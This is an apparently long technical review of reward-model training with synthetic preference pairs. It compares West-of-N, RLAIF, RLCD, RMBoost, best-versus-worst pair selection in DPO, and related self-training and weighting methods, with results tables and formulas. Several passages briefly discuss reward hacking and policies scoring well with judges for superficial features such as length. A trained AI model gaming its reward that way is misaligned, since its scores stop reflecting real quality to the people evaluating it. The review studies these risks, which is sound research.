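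Best-of-64 win rates don't reliably predict win rates after reinforcement learning. On TL;DR, adding RLAIF pairs raised the best-of-64 win rate, as judged by the Autorater, from 85.2% to 88.3%, but lowered the win rate after reinforcement learning from 82.2% to 81.2%. With RLCD, the best-of-64 win rate rose to 86.8% and the win rate after reinforcement learning fell to 78.2%. One likely reason is that best-of-64 can only choose among answers that the original policy writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The Helpful and Harmless results are therefore less informative about trained policies.

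### West-of-N without human preference labels

Pace and colleagues also ran West-of-N on TL;DR with teachers trained only on synthetic pairs. With an RLAIF teacher, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.9%. The best-of-64 win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 74.8%, compared with 75.0% for West-of-N with a teacher trained on human labels. They conclude that the fully synthetic version performs similarly.

When GPT-4 was the judge, however, RLAIF accounted for almost all of the gain, scoring 74.5% without West-of-N. When the Autorater was the judge, adding West-of-N raised the score from 83.0% to 86.2%, but the version that started from human labels scored 90.4%, and its accuracy was also 2.6 points higher. The policy had still learned to summarize from human-written examples, so the only human data missing were the preference labels.

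With an RLCD teacher, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.1%. The gain was 0.8 points for RLCD, 1.3 for RLAIF and 1.6 for human labels, so more accurate starting models gained more. Pace and colleagues expected this because a better teacher mislabels fewer pairs, but it means that West-of-N helps least when the original labels are bad.

### Why both extremes matter

The revision compares West-of-N on TL;DR with two simpler ways of making pairs. In one, the teacher labels two random answers, and the other pairs the best of N answers with a random one.

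| Added to half the human labels | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate (Autorater) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Random pairs (plain self-training) | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best against random | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Best against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Only West-of-N improved accuracy. Pace and colleagues attribute this to label errors, which they expect to be rarest when the two answers are furthest apart. This explains why random pairs did badly, but not why best-against-random pairs led to even lower accuracy. In the simple model from the previous section, the teacher would label about 91% of best-against-random pairs correctly, compared with 75% of random pairs. Perhaps the student learns to rate ordinary answers as bad, because the rejected answer in these pairs is typical. The 0.7-point difference might also be chance.

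Increasing N helped throughout the range the researchers tested. The new pairs made the reward model worse at N = 2, but it soon overtook the half-label model as N grew. GPT-4 also agreed with more of the new labels as N grew, and eventually agreed with them far more often than with high-confidence human labels. A pairwise teacher produced better labels and a better student than a pointwise one.

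Pace and colleagues saw no downturn in these results up to N = 64, and so no sign of reward hacking. This is evidence against gross errors, such as high scores for gibberish, but weaker evidence against a mild bias towards length, which the pairs can pass on even when GPT-4 agrees with the labels.

Larger samples also made the selected answers less typical of the policy. But even at N = 64, the policy assigned these answers a probability orders of magnitude higher than the answers in the human dataset, because it had generated them itself. The best answers were more probable than the worst ones, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning had already partly aligned the policy with human preferences. However, the probability of the best answer fell as N grew. If the policy fully matched the preferences, the best answer would also be the most probable one, so reinforcement learning could still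 improve the policy.

Keeping only the pairs on which the teacher was most confident raised both accuracy and the quality of the best-of-64 answers. Removing the least probable pairs raised accuracy by less, but the reward model then picked better answers from the policy's samples. Pace and colleagues take this as evidence that on-policy pairs have benefits that accuracy on old human pairs does not measure.

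A later experiment in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) also supports using on-policy pairs. GPT-4.1 labelled two sets of answer pairs, one from the policy, a small Qwen model, and one from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Chasing the Tail* trained a reward model on each set and used it to train the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy's win rate was 26.8% with the reward model trained on its own answers and 22.4% with the one trained on Gemini's.

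### A second round

After training the policy with reinforcement learning, Pace and colleagues ran the procedure again on TL;DR, using the first student as the teacher and new answers from the updated policy. Human-labelled pairs still made up half of the training data. Meta had updated its reward model in a similar way for Llama 2, but with new human labels each time.

| TL;DR reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-64 (Autorater) | Best-of-64 (GPT-4) |
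|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| After one round of West-of-N | 72.5 | 90.4 | 75.0 |
| After two rounds | 71.5 | 91.2 | 80.8 |

The second round reversed more than half of the gain in accuracy, but GPT-4's win rate rose by 5.8 points, about three standard errors. Pace and colleagues explain that the human test pairs are off-policy, while the second round trains the reward model on the better answers of an improved policy. Its accuracy on the human pairs can fall even as it becomes more useful.

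This explanation is plausible, especially since accuracy was already a poor guide in the RLCD comparison. But according to the paper, the 64 candidate answers came from the original fine-tuned policy, not the updated one, so the first-round pairs were the on-policy ones for this test. The explanation can still work if the updated policy's typical answers resemble the original policy's best ones, because best-of-64 requires telling those best answers apart.

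The second round may also have made the reward model better at finding answers that GPT-4 rates highly for superficial reasons. The Autorater's win rate rose by only 0.8 points, although at 90% it had little room to rise. In the *Chasing the Tail* experiment, training the reward model on both Qwen's and Gemini's answers raised the policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, as judged by GPT-4.1, but the policy's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, stayed at 0.30. *Chasing the Tail* attributes the higher win rate to superficial features that the judge rates highly. The risk of this was greater there because GPT-4.1 had also labelled the training pairs, whereas GPT-4 labelled nothing in the TL;DR experiments.

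Human raters could have helped to settle which explanation is right. Testing a policy trained against the second-round reward model could also have helped, but Pace and colleagues report only accuracy and best-of-64 results for that model.

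## How later work tested and changed the choice of best and worst

West-of-N gets reliable labels by sampling answers until two of them differ widely in quality. Later researchers questioned whether to label finished answers at all, and whether the best and worst answers make the most useful training pair.

### Writing the worse answer on purpose

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), at Google and Emory University, decide which of two answers will be labelled better before the second one is written. A language model first answers the prompt. It then receives this answer, a list of criteria such as accuracy and coverage, and an instruction to write a second answer that is worse, or better, on a few of them.

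One RMBoost example uses a Reddit post by someone whose parents' car had broken down. The parents called AAA, a roadside-assistance service, but a police officer made them use another company, which charged $115. The model's first summary covers all of this. Its second, deliberately worse summary leaves out AAA and the order to move the car at once. RMBoost marks the first summary as preferred without scoring either one.

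Shen and colleagues argue that labelling finished answers is too noisy, because the labeller has to weigh several criteria at once. Language models are much better, they think, at following an instruction to spoil or improve an answer. To compare the two approaches, they treat training on synthetic pairs as training on human-labelled pairs in which each example has a weight

$$w = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}{P_{\text{human}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}$$

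where $l$ is the label. If every weight is 1, the synthetic data introduce no bias. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 99% of the time, and a machine labeller flips 20% of labels. The machine-labelled data then favour B about 21% of the time instead of 1%, so the wrong label has a weight of about 21.

RMBoost aims to avoid this kind of labeling error, but it uses a second answer that the model would not normally have written. The weight then depends on how much more likely the special instruction makes that answer. Shen and colleagues assume that this shift in the answers does less harm than the wrong labels.

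Their derivation assumes that the intended label is always correct. But in an optional check they ran, a prompted language model compared the two answers and rejected about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those rejections were probably the checker's mistakes, but the assumption still looks too optimistic. The derivation also assumes that the labeller has the same error rate on every pair. That fits RLAIF better than West-of-N, which is meant to select pairs that the teacher is unlikely to mislabel.

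Shen and colleagues compared RMBoost directly with West-of-N. They generated the synthetic data with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, and trained four smaller reward models on human pairs, synthetic pairs or both. These are the percentage accuracies for one of the four, PaLM 2-XXS.

| Training pairs | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 70.3 | 90.6 | 71.5 |
| Human + RLAIF | 64.1 | 89.6 | 70.3 |
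| Human + West-of-N | 67.2 | 93.0 | 71.1 |
| Human + RLCD | 70.3 | 93.8 | 72.3 |
| Human + RMBoost | 75.0 | 93.8 | 72.7 |

Across all four reward models, with and without human data, RMBoost beat West-of-N in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Adding West-of-N pairs to human data often made the reward model worse than one trained on human data alone.

This result counts against West-of-N, but the comparison has weaknesses. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from only 256 test pairs, which would give a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Three quarters of the gaps between RMBoost and West-of-N are under 3 points. The consistency across the 24 comparisons is more convincing than any single gap, although they reuse the same synthetic data and test sets.

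The West-of-N baseline may also have been weak. The experimental section describes it in one sentence and doesn't state how many answers were sampled or which model ranked them. PaLM 2-L wrote the answers, so they were off-policy for the smaller models. This matters for a further test, in which each reward model picked the best of nine answers from a smaller model and a judge usually preferred the RMBoost model's pick.

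RLCD also beat West-of-N in all 24 comparisons, whereas Pace and colleagues had found that RLCD pairs lowered accuracy on TL;DR. Differences in the prompts may explain much of this reversal. For question answering, at least, Shen and colleagues gave RLCD a full guideline on what makes an answer good or bad, while Pace and colleagues asked for a "coherent" or an "incoherent" summary. RMBoost also depends on its guideline. When Shen and colleagues removed the detailed criteria, one reward model's accuracy on QA Feedback fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with human data alone.

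### Best-and-worst pairs in DPO

Many developers use best-and-worst pairs without training a new reward model. They sample several answers, often five, score them with an existing reward model and train the policy on the best and worst with DPO. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training. Training therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

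Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether more samples make this method better. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and four policies, including Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured results on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, using a win rate corrected for answer length. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the highest-scoring answer always used as the preferred one.

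| Answers sampled | Rejected answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | none | 23.8 |
| 5 | worst | 45.2 |
| 20 | worst | 46.9 |
| 60 | worst | 43.0 |
| 200 | worst | 43.1 |
| 400 | worst | 42.0 |
| 200 | two standard deviations below the mean | 48.1 |
| 400 | two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |

Going from 5 samples to 400 lowered the win rate by about 3 points. With 805 questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance, but the win rate without the length correction fell by almost 6 points. Choosing a less extreme rejected answer had a clearer advantage, of 5 points with 200 samples and 7 points with 400. The other three policies also gained from it, by 0.7 to 3.7 points.

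The rejected answer didn't have to be especially bad. With 200 samples, Xiao and colleagues got a win rate of 47.7% by pairing the best answer with one of average score. When they instead paired it with an answer two standard deviations above the mean, the win rate was only 25.9%, barely better than with no training. So a fairly wide gap in scores helps, and the gap seems too wide only when the rejected answer comes from the very bottom of the sample.

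If the scores follow a normal distribution, about five of 200 answers score more than two standard deviations below the mean, and the worst answer is on average about 2.7 below. That is a small difference in score for a 5-point difference in win rate. Perhaps the few lowest-scoring answers are bad in some unusual way, such as being garbled or off-topic, and the policy learns little from them about ordinary mistakes.

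Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, since the best-and-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the pairings they compared but not the best policy. They also argue mathematically that the gap between the extreme scores grows with the number of samples until the loss provides almost no training signal. This argument is loose, because it puts the external reward model's scores into the DPO loss, where the policy's own log-probabilities belong. Still, a policy can probably learn quickly to separate an excellent answer from a terrible one.

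Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the best of all the answers and rejecting the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, though it averages only about 1.2 below. The gain is also modest. Their method reached 49.1% with 400 samples per prompt, compared with 48.2% for an earlier team's DPO run, which they quote, with five.

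### Why a reward model may need the worst answers

The DPO result may not apply to West-of-N, which trains a reward model rather than a policy. A policy only has to write good answers, so making a terrible answer even less likely achieves little once the policy almost never writes it. But a reward model has to score whatever the policy writes during reinforcement learning, including strange answers that the original policy rarely produced. Training on terrible answers could help it recognise them.

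The available evidence fits this difference. Pace and colleagues found that reward models trained on the best and worst answers beat those trained on the best and a random one, while Xiao and colleagues found that a policy did better when the rejected answer was average rather than the worst. Pace and colleagues also saw no decline up to N = 64, whereas Xiao and colleagues' DPO results had dropped by 60 samples.

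But the two experiments also differ in their training data. Half of the West-of-N student's data came from the original human pairs, which include many close comparisons, while Xiao and colleagues trained only on the new pairs. A reward model trained only on extreme pairs might do worse than Pace and colleagues' results suggest.

### How many answers to sample

Pukdee and Balcan studied the effect of N on reward models mathematically in May 2026. They assume that each answer has a true quality and that an oracle always identifies the best and worst correctly. In their simplest version, the best and worst answers come from separate samples of N. The reward function that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss is then

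$$r(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{worst}}(y)} + c$$

where $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is the best of N answers, $P_{\text{worst}}(y)$ is the probability that it is the worst, and $c$ is a constant for each prompt. This function ranks all answers correctly. If the policy has very many possible answers, each of them rare, the formula simplifies to

$$r(y) = (N-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u} + c$$

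where $u$ is the share of the policy's answers that are worse than $y$.

The margin is the gap between two answers' scores under this function. If one answer is better than 60% of the policy's output and another is better than 40%, their margin is about 0.8 at N = 2 and 12 at N = 16. A real reward model estimates these scores and ranks two answers wrongly only if its error is larger than their margin, so larger margins make the ranking easier to learn.

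West-of-N takes both answers from the same sample, so the oracle's best answer always beats its worst. No example contradicts another, and the loss keeps pushing the scores apart. Pukdee and Balcan prove that if the model's scores have a fixed limit, the result quickly approaches that of taking the best and worst answers from separate samples as N grows.

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that the reward model will face later. Pukdee and Balcan define it as

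$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions that the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ puts between two answers. If connectivity is low, two reward functions can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree on the test pairs. The training data then give the model little reason to choose the right one.

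A larger N lowers connectivity because more of the pairs combine an answer near the top of the policy's quality range with one near the bottom. The preferred answer comes from the lower three quarters of the policy's output 56% of the time at N = 2, but only 1% of the time at N = 16. Very few of the training pairs then compare two middling answers or two good ones.

The proofs only partly support this explanation for West-of-N. The main accuracy bound applies to pairs made of the best answer and an independent random one. For best-and-worst pairs, the theorem's upper bound on connectivity approaches a constant as N grows, so it doesn't prove that connectivity must fall. Pukdee and Balcan did find that it fell in a synthetic experiment.

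They recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce, because wide margins help a model learn from few pairs. When labels are plentiful, they recommend a small N and more pairs. In the synthetic experiment, which used a uniform distribution over only 16 possible answers, a small N eventually gave higher accuracy. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8.

They also tested the advice on UltraFeedback prompts, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The oracle, which also labelled the test pairs, was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, a reward model trained by Liu and colleagues. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but required generating 32,768 answers, twice the 16,384 needed at N = 2. Even with the most data, though, N = 2 never gave higher accuracy than the larger values of N. Best-and-worst pairs worked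 better than best-and-random pairs when there were few pairs, and about equally well when there were many.

The missing crossover may mean that low connectivity matters less in practice. Pukdee and Balcan suggest that the real test pairs, unlike the synthetic ones, were not spread evenly over all possible comparisons. It could also be partly because they froze the language model and trained only a final linear layer, which leaves fewer reward functions for the data to distinguish. Missing comparisons might harm a fully trained reward model more.

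The advice on scarce labels depends on what counts as one label. Pukdee and Balcan say that a tournament can find the best of N answers in at most $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. The 2,048 pairs at N = 16 would therefore need at least 30,720 comparisons, while the 8,192 pairs at N = 2 need 8,192. If people judge two answers at a time, a large N takes more of their time for the same accuracy. A large N makes more sense when prompts are scarce, or when a person can pick the best of many answers at a glance, as with images.

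The advice seems to favour a small N for West-of-N, because its labels are easy to produce. But the theory assumes an oracle, while West-of-N has an imperfect teacher. It therefore leaves out the gain in label accuracy from a larger N and the danger that the teacher passes on its biases. The theory supports trying values of N below 64 and using the saved compute for more prompts, but it doesn't determine how far to lower N.

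Pukdee and Balcan also varied the mix of answers they drew pairs from. On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones hurt it considerably. They explain that answers of middling quality help a reward model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. This might be a problem for repeated rounds of West-of-N, because an improved policy writes fewer bad answers.

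### Other ways to self-train a reward model

Self-training can also work without sampling new answers. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with existing pairs and hid most of the human labels. They trained a pairwise model on the remaining labels, used it to predict the hidden ones, and kept only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8. They then retrained the model on these predictions and the human labels, and repeated the process.

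Trained on one-sixteenth of the labels, Llama-3-8B scored 68.8% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Three rounds of self-training raised this to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for a model trained on all the labels. This gain in accuracy is much larger than West-of-N's, although the benchmarks and starting points differ. The result also suggests that plain self-training did badly in Pace and colleagues' experiments partly because it kept the uncertain labels. However, the self-trained model is pairwise, so it could serve as a West-of-N teacher but not as the student.

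Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) extended self-training to reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. For *GRAM-R²*, they trained a separate model on about 40,500 examples with written explanations, to explain why a given label is correct. This model added explanations to a million labelled pairs. The reward model then labelled 1.5 million more pairs over three rounds, and the separate model explained those labels too.

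Wang and colleagues took a majority vote over several predictions and discarded low-confidence labels, because a model that can justify any label can also justify a wrong one. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting model was 10.1 points more accurate on RM-Bench, another reward-model test, than an ordinary scoring model, and 6.9 points more accurate than a model that generates a preference without reasoning. Self-training accounts for only part of these gains, because they also include the effect of the explanations on the human-labelled pairs. West-of-N and He and colleagues' method both used self-training for reward models earlier, although Wang and colleagues believed theirs was the first to do so.

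### What cheap labels are worth

Adding machine labels does not necessarily improve a reward model. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) combined 45,000 human preferences from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, with 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's labels matched the human choice on 68% of pairs. When every example counted equally, training on the combined data worked better than training on the Gemini labels alone, but no better than training on the human labels alone.

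Driss and colleagues then learned a separate weight for each example. They calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's loss on a small set of trusted preferences, and adjusted the weights to reduce that loss. Adding Gemini's labels to the human labels gave better results than the human labels alone only after this weighting had reduced the influence of harmful Gemini labels.

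This experiment did not use best-and-worst pairs, so it doesn't test West-of-N directly, but it does suggest a different way to filter such pairs. West-of-N's confidence filter relies on the teacher's own judgement, and a teacher can be confident about a biased choice. Driss and colleagues instead weight examples using outside evidence about which ones help. Learning the weights takes a few thousand trusted preferences and a lot of computation, but Driss and colleagues could do it with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and reuse the weights to improve models of up to 7 billion.
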